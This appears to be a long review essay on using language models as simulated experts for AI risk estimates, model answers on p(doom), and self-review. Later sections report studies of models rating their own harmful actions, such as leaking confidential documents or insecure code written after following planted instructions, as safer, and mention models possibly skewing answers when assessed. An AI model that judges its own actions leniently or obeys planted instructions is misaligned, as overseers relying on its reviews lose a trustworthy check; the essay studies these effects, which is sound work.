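One of the ten estimates went wrong because the question's wording didn't match what the researchers meant. The experts' worksheet said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was what the average ransom is across all successful attacks. Read literally, that includes victims who pay nothing, so the starting point is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five personas started there with each model, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The human experts all gave the amount paid by those who pay, as the researchers had intended.

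The models' interpretation was defensible, but it would distort the total. The risk model already includes the chance that the victim pays as one of its six steps, so using $165,000 would count non-payment twice and make the ransom part of the loss 70% too low, regardless of the panel's views on AI.

The revision round made Opus 4.1's results worse. The one persona that had started from $550,000 cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 because the summary showed that it was far above the others. The matching GPT-5.1 persona kept its figure and correctly suspected that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Delphi relies on experts who notice such errors and keep their own estimates, but the anonymous summary also shows them how far they are from the majority.

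When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, every persona's starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels. The Opus 4.1 panel's estimate rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level, so some real disagreement remained. With a human panel, finding and fixing the problem with the wording would have meant calling the experts back.

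The same misreading might explain part of SaferAI's result. Its simulated experts estimated quantities up to 70% lower than the human experts did, and $165,000 is exactly 70% below $550,000. This could be a coincidence, since SaferAI used a different model and different prompts. Comparing Sonnet 4.5's individual ransom estimates with the two starting points would show whether it is.

### Five personas, one model

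A panel is useful because its members know different things and make different mistakes. Personas are meant to provide this variety but do so only weakly, and the choice of model affected the ransomware estimates more. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After the personas read the summary, the average difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4.

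Lorenz and Fritz also replaced the five specialists with five copies of one persona, a skilled general forecaster. On a separate set of malware estimates, this changed GPT-5.1's average by 3.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 1.9. Describing the model as a malware analyst or a compliance officer evidently adds little to the knowledge it uses. Five personas are more like one expert asked five times than five experts. Averaging their estimates removes little of the error they share, as is also true of averaging repeated answers to the same prompt.

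This also makes the panel look more certain than it should. On one measure of spread, the human experts' estimates started at 0.73 and ended at 0.55, while those of GPT-5.1's personas started at 0.10. Readers of a Delphi study usually take close agreement as a sign that the answer is well established. With simulated experts, it may only show that one model wrote all the answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the differences between models instead. This is sensible, although two models can share a mistake.

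### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz tested their method on numbers that can be checked, because nobody can observe how many gangs would exist in a hypothetical world. They used published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks for AI agents, which are language models equipped with tools to carry out tasks. In one of the benchmarks, CyberGym, agents must write code that triggers known flaws. Lorenz and Fritz hid one result at a time, gave the panel the other results and descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the missing success rate.

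| Benchmark | Correlation with the true rate, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 | Average miss in points, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 | Average miss from guessing the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97 and 0.95 | 5.7 and 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97 and 0.98 | 4.5 and 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91 and 0.93 | 5.6 and 4.9 | 16.7 |

These are good results. The correlations are high, and the small average errors show that the estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, which correlation alone can't detect. Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well. However, the experiment used only one round of estimates, so it didn't test whether the summary and revision help.

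The BountyBench correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Agents found at most 12.5% of the flaws on their own but repaired up to 90% of those they were shown. A rater who knew only that repairing flaws is easier than finding them would reach a correlation of 0.79. When Lorenz and Fritz looked at each type of task separately, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

The personas' stated ranges were less reliable than their estimates. Depending on the benchmark, the true rate fell inside the range only 39% to 80% of the time. This matters for a risk model like SaferAI's, which uses the ranges to calculate its averages.

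### Knowledge or reputation

When the researchers replaced the names of the agents and the benchmark with neutral labels, the panels became much less accurate. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while restoring the description of the benchmark barely helped.

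The negative values come from the design of the test and don't mean that the panels did worse than guessing. Hiding a high result lowers the average of the remaining results, and hiding a low one raises it. A rater who always answered with that average would therefore get a correlation of exactly −1. With the names hidden, the panels had little to go on except the other numbers, so a negative correlation is to be expected.

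The collapse shows that the panels used the information they received, as any sound method must, and that they relied on other AI models' results. In one example, a persona placed GPT-4o below two Claude models and above OpenAI's o3-mini, looked up the results of those three and chose a number in between. This takes a good sense of which AI models are generally stronger, but no understanding of what makes an agent good at breaking into computers.

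The models are unlikely to have simply remembered the scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench results without showing the other agents, GPT-5.1 missed by 18.9 points on average, about four times its error in the main test, and Opus 4.1 missed by 13.4, about three times its error. Accuracy also remained fairly good for agents whose results came out after the models' training data ended. But these checks address only memorised scores, and a model can know an agent's reputation without remembering its score.

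Some of the agent descriptions may also have given the panel part of the answer, if it saw the description of the agent whose result was missing. The description of Claude 4 Opus on Cybench mentions its "higher success rate", and another calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet an incremental improvement on earlier versions.

The rules of thumb that Lorenz and Fritz compared with the panels were all averages of other results. Comparing the panels with a ranking of models by release date, or by scores on tests unrelated to security, would show how much their estimates reflect beyond reputation. Another quick test would be to swap the names of two agents but keep their descriptions the same. BountyBench allows a similar test without any swapping, because it includes the same model in different agents. OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when run in the company's own coding tool but 35% when run in a simpler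 research tool. The model's name can't predict that difference, and the panels also did worst on BountyBench once the type of task was held constant.

The distinction matters because a simulated expert in the ransomware study can't rely on reputation. The expert is told that an unnamed AI can solve a certain puzzle, and has to work out what this means for criminals. A model can do well on the benchmark test by recognising names and filling in a gap between known numbers. The test doesn't measure whether the model can infer how gangs will behave from the puzzle an AI can solve, which is the ability the risk model depends on.

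### What passing a substitute test can prove

Lorenz and Fritz treat their tests as conditions that any reliable method must meet, so failing one would disqualify a method but passing them all would not prove it reliable. That is a reasonable approach when the target can't be observed. A pass is stronger evidence the more closely the substitute resembles the target, and here they differ greatly, since the substitute has up to 22 similar cases with known answers and the target has none.

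On CyberGym, the panels' estimates were also furthest off in the highest range, for an agent that had outperformed every agent the panel was shown. Accuracy matters most for risk modelling in this situation, because forecasts about future AI always involve systems more capable than those already observed. Similarly, in the comparisons with human experts, the simulated panels' estimates were close to the humans' near known starting values but diverged as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

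A rater that responds to evidence is only partly reassuring, because it can change its estimate in the right direction by the wrong amount. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a study of sea-level rise, then added a few years of newer measurements in which the ice sheets had barely departed from their earlier trend. GPT-5.1's median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. A fall seems reasonable, but the test doesn't show whether 20% was too much or too little, and Lorenz and Fritz don't claim it was right.

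SaferAI's simulated experts did not fully pass a consistency check that requires no known answer. The prompts stated that the hypothetical AI could solve the given task and all easier ones, so the estimated risk should never fall as the tasks get harder, but Sonnet 4.5's estimates sometimes fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that their ranking of the tasks may be wrong, or that the human experts kept their estimates in order only because they saw all the tasks at once. One human expert also made an error, estimating a factor with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the latter.

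The remaining support for the simulated panels' estimates is their agreement with human experts, which depends on the humans agreeing with each other. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had two small groups estimate the chance that a criminal gang succeeds in creating malware with an AI's help. Without AI, the chance was 25%. The two groups' estimates were close for the easiest task but differed by 16.6 percentage points on average across all five tasks. When Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to simulated panels, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of the first group's on average, and Opus 4.1's were within 12.8.

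GPT-5.1 was much closer to one human group than the two groups were to each other. Because the groups were 16.6 points apart, its closeness to the first put it at least 11.6 points from the second. The human baseline also included very few people. After the researchers removed answers from two people who had misunderstood the question, the estimates for the third and fourth tasks came from three people in the first group and two in the second. On the fourth task, the first group averaged 58%, and both people in the second group said 33%.

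In their discussions, the first group thought that many gangs have limited skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought real malware development was much messier than any puzzle, and doubted that many gangs would know how to use the AI well. A simulated panel that agrees with one group doesn't settle this factual disagreement. SaferAI's tenfold gap also doesn't show that the simulated experts were wrong, because the nine humans may have overestimated the threat.

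Testing individual steps would give better evidence. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of controlled trials, in which some participants attempt a task with an AI and others without. Such a trial could check one or two of the six probabilities in the ransomware model, but not the number of gangs or how often they attack, which are the estimates on which the panels disagree most. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

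### AI models estimating what AI models can do

The simulated experts estimate what criminals could achieve with an AI like the one simulating them. In the ransomware study, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the experts and also used its Cybench score as the level for the best available AI. Jackson and colleagues call the general problem "epistemic circularity" and warn that more capable models might also recognise when someone is assessing them and skew their answers.

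Open favouritism probably doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's low figures. The prompts described a hypothetical AI by the tasks it could solve and named no company to favour. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same developer, gave far higher estimates than the human experts, which doesn't fit a general tendency of Anthropic's models to play down the danger. But the two studies used different prompts, so the comparison can't rule out a bias specific to Sonnet 4.5.

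A shared blind spot is harder to rule out. Criminals rarely publish how they use AI, so a model's training data may contain little about it, in which case the model's estimate would not show that anything is missing. Human experts have the same problem to some extent, but a few investigate attacks for a living and may have seen things that never reached the public internet.

The benchmark tests can be used to check for favouritism, because the names are visible and the true results are known. Both panels estimated the success rates of agents built on Claude and on OpenAI's models. If the models favoured their own developer's agents, Opus 4.1 would have a higher signed error for Claude agents, and GPT-5.1 would have a higher one for OpenAI's agents. As with the incident reports, errors that both models shared would point to reputation instead. Lorenz and Fritz report the panels' errors by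 model and benchmark but not by the agent's developer. This comparison could use the existing estimates, but with about 20 agents on each of two benchmarks and ten on the third, it could detect only a fairly large bias.

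## AI models asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe

The simulated panels gave ten separate estimates for one danger. Researchers have also asked models for the whole risk from AI as a single probability, which people in the field call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that there is no scientific way to determine p(doom), so researchers can only compare a model's answer with other answers from models or people.

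### 241 models and one survey question

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model also had to give a 90% interval around its estimate, choose the most likely cause from a list of four, and add a short explanation. Kauk ran every model five times at each of its available reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. The study took 3,330 requests and cost about $35.

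| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Each model's figure is the average of its runs at default settings. Averaging makes the models look somewhat more alike than single answers would. Judging by the reliability figures below, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

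The models agreed even more closely on the cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and a race between competitors in 10%. They almost never chose malicious use. Kauk shuffled the four causes for each request, so their order can't explain these choices.

The comparison with the researchers is weakened because the models were probably given more information. Kauk copied the question word for word, but the rest of the prompt describes four ways AI could cause the disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and automated warfare. Those descriptions come from a separate overview of AI risks, so the researchers presumably answered without them. Reading them could make a catastrophe seem more likely. Asking the models the question alone as well would show how much of the 10% is due to the descriptions.

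### Price, release date, reasoning and chance

More expensive models gave higher estimates. A typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) gave an estimate of 7.0%, compared with 13.2% for one priced at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability, since the strongest models tend to cost the most.

Newer models' estimates were no higher or lower than those of older models, but they agreed more closely with each other. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released on or after that date. More reasoning left the estimate almost unchanged and mainly raised the upper end of the interval, which was 2.7 points higher at maximum effort than at medium effort. No one can test whether these intervals are wide enough, but in the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz, where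 the true values were known, the models' intervals were often too narrow.

A single answer from a model is a poor guide to its average answer. The intraclass correlation, which here measures how well the answers distinguish one model, at one setting, from another, was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the mean of five. At 0.54, nearly half of the variation among single answers is chance. Together with the spread in the table, this implies that one model's answers typically vary by about 4 percentage points from run to run, so a model that averages 10% could easily answer 6% or 14%. If a journalist asks two chatbots once each and reports that one gives a higher probability, the difference may well be due to chance.

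### Why the models' agreement is weak evidence

The models share errors, as the personas on a simulated panel do, so the spread of their 241 estimates doesn't show how accurate the average is. An error of 30 points shared by every model would leave the spread unchanged. If the estimates were independent measurements of the same quantity, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 points, putting p(doom) between 9.6% and 10.8%, which is absurdly precise for an unprecedented event.

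The models probably share some errors. The 33 developers contributed an average of about seven models each, and models from different developers learn from much of the same text. That text includes many published estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and Elon Musk puts it at up to 20%. Kauk searched the models' explanations for words such as "survey", "experts" and "forecasters", and 18% of the explanations contained at least one. Published views probably influenced more answers than that, because a model can repeat a familiar figure without mentioning its source.

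Telling a model to think for itself doesn't remove this influence. The AI vendor Opper asked 49 models to reason out their own estimates instead of "just parroting" someone else's, and the combined answer was still 10% to 20%. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, another informal exercise, one model supported its position by citing expert surveys with medians of 5% to 10%.

Developers also train their models in similar ways after the models have learned from text. If that training rewards measured answers, it would make extreme estimates rare, much as the models scoring clock drawings avoided the ends of the scale. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. This training could explain why the models' answers vary so much less than the human opinions they learned from, but nobody has shown that it does.

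The models' median answer was 10%, so they can't simply have copied the 2023 survey, whose median was 5%. The organisers repeated the survey in December 2024, and according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question had risen to 10%, the same as the models'. But those results came out only in September 2026, after most of the 241 models had been released. The same public debate more likely influenced both the researchers and the models, though the match could also be a coincidence.

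The agreement might also depend on the question's wording. The question in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* compared disempowered humans to pet cats and offered a choice of ranges. Three of the five models picked 26–50%. Five answers are weak evidence, but Kauk used only one prompt, in English, and recommends trying others.

Because the range is narrow, a user who asks several chatbots may get an answer of about 10% from each and could reasonably conclude that experts have settled the question. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

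### Could capable models know something about the risk?

Kauk also considers whether expensive models give higher estimates partly because they know more about what they can do. Experiments suggest that models have some knowledge of their own behaviour, which the next section examines, and this knowledge might grow with capability. Kauk says that the results fit this explanation but don't show that it is correct.

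Other explanations would fit too. A stronger model may have learned more of the literature on AI risk, or may reproduce it more faithfully. Self-knowledge would also answer only a small part of the question, which is about all future AI. Even a model that understood its own abilities perfectly would have to guess what later systems will be able to do, how carefully companies will use them and whether governments will step in.

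One of the two tests Kauk proposes is to check whether the estimates follow measured capability instead of price. Anyone could do this by comparing the models' public answers with their benchmark scores. But a positive result wouldn't show whether the cause was self-knowledge or wider reading.

The other test is to withhold published estimates from a model's training. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text would contain no probabilities of an AI catastrophe. If that copy gave a much lower or more erratic answer, this would suggest that the usual answer of 10% is repeated from published estimates. If both copies answered 10%, the copy trained without the estimates could not have taken the figure from them, though it could still have learned the arguments behind them.

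A third test would change what the model can do without changing what it has read about AI risk. Developers could train one copy in a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, and another in an equally difficult but harmless one, using material that never discusses AI risk. If only the first copy's estimate rose, that would be some evidence that the estimate reflects the model's abilities, but it would not show that the new estimate was more accurate.

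### How far human experts disagree

Individual human estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Group averages depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% when the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, but people who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be more worried than most. The researcher surveys may be skewed in a similar way, to a lesser degree, because only about a tenth of those invited to the 2024 survey replied.

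Asking for the probability of extinction also draws attention to extinction. In a survey described by Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only about 3% of researchers seem to have named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. This is compatible with a median estimate of 5% or 10%, because someone can believe in a 10% chance of extinction and still worry more about misuse today. A probability given on request is therefore a poor measure of how much a person or a model would stress the danger unprompted.

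Larger studies have asked experts about more specific outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in late 2025. For each of 24 AI risks within their expertise, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years. These are the levels in the AI incident table above, where "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

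For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts on average saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments take no further measures. The figure was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%. But the experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes, especially for risks without historical precedent, such as AI that pursues the wrong goals.

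The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports much lower probabilities for a much worse event, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years because of AI. In May and June 2026, the median expert on its panel put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The median estimates for the same event by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

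| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 language models | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None given | 10% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same | None given | 5% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2024 | The same | None given | 10% (median) |
| Forecasting panel, experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% or 10% (median), depending on AI progress |
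| Delphi study, experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |

The table covers three different outcomes and three different periods, so the repeated 10% is less meaningful than it looks. The survey question that Kauk used gives no period. Two raters could answer it for different periods, such as this century and the next thousand years, and give different estimates even if they agreed about everything else. Disempowerment also need not involve any deaths, so a scenario without deaths could count in the first three rows but not in the fourth.

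Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement between the two expert studies. The forecasting panel also considered a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it at most a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. The Delphi experts came close to that figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the gap may exist because the Delphi study used means instead of medians and included harms such as lost democracy. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the specialists have no record of accurate forecasting and may be unusually worried about their own subject.

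Superforecasters, people who have predicted accurately in the past, tend to give lower estimates of extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. But the institute's superforecasters gave the smaller event, which would be severe but survivable, a 70% chance by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. A person's estimate for such harm is therefore a poor guide to their estimate for extinction, and the same could be true of models.

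### Whether 10% is self-serving

A model that favoured AI would presumably understate the danger, since alarming estimates could lead to restrictions on AI. Comparing the models' estimates with researchers' doesn't establish whether the models do this. In 2023, the researchers' median was 5 points below the models' median, but their mean was 6 points above the models' mean because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' median equalled the models', and their mean was about 8 points higher. These comparisons also can't establish whether any of the figures is close to the true risk.

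Two of Kauk's findings count against the simplest kind of self-serving bias. The more expensive models gave higher estimates, and nearly all the models blamed loss of control over AI. A model protecting AI's reputation could easily have blamed malicious use by people instead. But rogue AI is a very common theme in writing about extinction, so a model could choose it out of familiarity and still understate the probability.

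On other subjects, models do favour AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries from real American job records. The models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched non-AI jobs. When the researchers swapped only the job titles, an AI title raised the estimate by 10.2%, although the AI jobs in these pairs actually paid only 2.7% more.

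The salary results don't imply that the same models would play down AI's dangers. A model that exaggerates how important or powerful AI is would overestimate both AI salaries and the chance of an AI catastrophe, while a model biased in favor of AI would overestimate the salaries but underestimate the danger. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with threats unrelated to AI.

### The same question about other threats

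Kauk asked only about AI. The natural next step is to ask models and people the same question about nuclear war, pandemics and other technologies. Their answers would show whether the models treat AI differently from other threats, even if nobody knows the true risks. For each threat, one would convert the probabilities into odds (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and divide the models' odds by the human odds. The measure of bias is then:

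$$B = \frac{\text{odds}_{\text{models}}(\text{AI})\,/\,\text{odds}_{\text{people}}(\text{AI})}{\text{odds}_{\text{models}}(\text{other})\,/\,\text{odds}_{\text{people}}(\text{other})}$$

A value below 1 means that, compared with people, the models are more lenient towards AI than towards the other threat. Suppose people put AI at 5% and nuclear war at 1%. If models answer 10% and 2%, *B* is close to 1, because their estimates are about twice the human ones for both threats. If they answer 10% and 4%, *B* is about 0.5, which counts as leniency towards AI even though their estimate for AI is still twice the human one.

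Some human estimates are already available for comparison. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at about 5%, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the total at one in six, with about 10 points from AI. AI accounts for about 60% of the risk in both estimates, although Ord's total is about three times as high. On the forecasting panel, the median expert attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

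It may therefore be better to ask models for AI's share of the total risk than for the probability of an AI catastrophe alone, provided that the question states how fast AI progresses. A model that put AI at 10% and all causes together at 12% would give AI far more than the usual share of the risk. If it put AI at 10% but all causes at 30%, it would give AI a much smaller share. Kauk's results are compatible with either set of estimates.

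Models could also be given the questions from the Delphi study, whose data are public. They would distribute 100 points over the same five levels of harm for each of the same 24 risks. Kauk's models almost never named malicious use as the most likely cause of extinction, while the Delphi experts picked weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk. These two questions are too different to show that models and experts disagree about malicious use, but giving models the Delphi questions would show whether they do. It would also show whether models are more lenient about faults in AI systems than about harm that people do with them.

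Models seem to agree closely about threats other than AI, too. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, reported high concern about climate change in all of its answers, compared with 49% of human respondents. The study measured concern rather than probability, and its prompts gave the models roles to play. Still, models may express more alarm than people about any threat that gets a lot of public attention. If so, comparing AI only with climate change or nuclear war could hide the effect, because all three are widely discussed. The comparison should also include a less prominent threat whose frequency can be measured, such as a large asteroid impact, for which astronomers can provide a reference rating that doesn't depend on opinion.

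## Models rating their own actions and predicting their own failures

Researchers can check what a model says about its own conduct by running the code it wrote or counting how often it breaks a rule. They can't check its estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe this way. Companies already rely on models' ratings of their own actions, and a rating that is too lenient can let a harmful action go ahead. For example, coding agents review their own changes before anyone merges them, and assistants that use tools judge whether a step is safe.

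### The same action in two conversations

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as their own. The researchers varied whether the model appeared to have produced the action and, separately, whether it really had.

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. In the baseline, the user presents a piece of code in a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn version, the code appears in an earlier assistant turn, as though the model had just written it, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model writes the code and rates it in one reply. The code's position implies who wrote it, so the prompt doesn't need to include that information. Researchers can put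 any text into an assistant turn, so they can also make a model appear to have written another model's code.

The study covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, although the paper lists eleven. In the main test, models wrote patches (small code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench collection. Automated tests showed which patches worked, and the study compared the models' ratings with those results. In other tests, models rated the risk of insecure code they had written after following instructions planted in the files, or of harmful steps taken with e-mail and other computer tools.

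The main result is an area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. GPT-5's AUC was 0.99 when it rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version.

A fall of this size can matter more than it sounds. Suppose the ratings of working and faulty patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and a company merges every patch above a cutoff that lets 95% of the working ones through. The share of faulty patches that it also merges is:

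$$\Phi\big(1.645 - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\big)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The company would merge 5% of the faulty patches at an AUC of 0.99, 37% at 0.92 and 46% at 0.89. Real ratings won't follow bell curves exactly, but the extra leniency went mostly to faulty patches. The ratings of working patches may have had less room to rise.

In a discussion of the *Self-Attribution Bias* post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher noticed that nearly all the raters seemed to give GPT-5's patches lower scores than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. He wondered whether models' ratings of code carry much information. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the almost perfect sorting implied by the 0.99, so a replication on other code would help. He did accept that the models had rated themselves more leniently.

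Models also gave lower risk ratings to actions that appeared to be their own. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch written by following planted instructions when the patch appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared to be its own. Such extreme changes were rare, but ratings fell this far five to ten times as often as they rose this far. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models gave a risky action a 20% lower risk rating after being made to take it.

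In the tests with computer tools, the researchers left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful step or took a safer one instead. A model that protests is unlikely to be lenient, so excluding these cases may make the bias look larger than it would be in actual use.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code, and found that more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. In some cases the bias did weaken as the reasoning grew longer, which they suspect is because a long stretch of reasoning makes the conversation look less like the one in which the model acted.

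### Telling a model that it wrote something

Telling a model that it wrote a piece of code affects its ratings much less than placing the code in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in fresh conversations and said that the model itself had written them, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

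*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions, then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Each model also rated labelled pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored about equally without labels. The average score was about 4.9 for selections labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 for those labelled "another language model". All ten models favoured the selections labelled as their own, and the true source made no difference.

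The two results are closer than they look, because a gap of 0.4 on a 1-to-7 scale is about 7% of the range and half a point out of ten is 5%. Stated authorship probably does shift ratings a little, and Chae and colleagues used a design sensitive enough to detect it. The much larger shifts in the code tests must have another cause.

### Why tests on stored examples miss the effect

To test whether its model is a good reviewer, a company will usually collect actions, label them as safe or dangerous, and have the model rate them. Most of these actions will come from people or other models. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias often disappears when a model rates actions it didn't produce. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUC of 0.99 even when the prompt made them look like its own work. A company that set its cutoff based on that result might then use the model to review code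 the model wrote itself, where the AUC could be nearer 0.9.

Taken alone, the test on stored examples can even suggest the opposite bias, that models are too hard on themselves. When the ten models rated the harmfulness of fixed essays, only three were more lenient on average towards essays presented as their own. The average over all ten was about half a point out of ten harsher. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most lenient, by 0.74 points, and Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.42.

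Tests on stored examples sometimes reveal a model's bias toward its own actions. In one set of 200 computer-use scenarios, some raters gave noticeably lower risk ratings when the action appeared to be theirs, even though none of them had produced any of the actions. But finding no bias on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unbiased, and a developer has to test the model on work it has just done. The study's conversations were short, so the size of the bias after an agent has worked for hours is unknown.

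### Consistency with earlier text, or recognition

GPT-5 recognised almost all its faulty patches in a fresh conversation, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it missed them when they appeared in its own turn.

A better explanation is that models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. They learn to continue a text plausibly, and people who have just handed in work seldom go on to call it dangerous. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct an error in the user's text but overlook the same error in their own output. Models that saw few corrections in training rarely wrote words such as "but" or "wait" after their own mistakes. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. Longer reasoning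 may have helped so little with the code ratings because it continues the same line of thought, while "Wait" interrupts it. Adding "Wait" to the code-rating prompts would be an easy way to test this.

*Who Flips?* (2026) found a similar bias towards statements attributed to the model itself. Seven models answered questions and then read an argument against their answer. On average, they changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier session than when the argument was anonymous.

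If consistency alone were the cause, a model would be equally lenient towards another model's code placed in its own turn, and that mostly didn't happen. Recognition could explain the difference, if a model can tell from the text that the code is its own. But if recognition alone were the cause, models would also be lenient towards their own code in fresh conversations, and the forum post reports minimal leniency there. The results therefore fit best if the code has to both appear in the model's turn and read like something the model would write. A reader of the post asked whether seeing the same content twice might be the cause, but repetition should affect other models' code as well.

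Researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own text, partly because the result depends on the scoring. A model that labels every text as its own would correctly identify all of its own work. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) gives a model's own texts and other models' texts equal weight, so a model that does this scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The code results don't depend on a model being able to name the author, because a vague familiarity that it can't report would be enough to produce them.

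Models also aren't lenient in every kind of self-review. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four mid-tier models corrections to drafts that broke a simple rule, such as writing everything in capitals. A program had confirmed that each correction worked. The models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts, while fresh models from other developers rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. With only 85 drafts, the difference could be due to chance, and some of the fresh models were much stricter than others, but there was no sign that models defended their own drafts. Models may accept faults that someone points out but be slow to find them unprompted, though nobody has tested that explanation directly.

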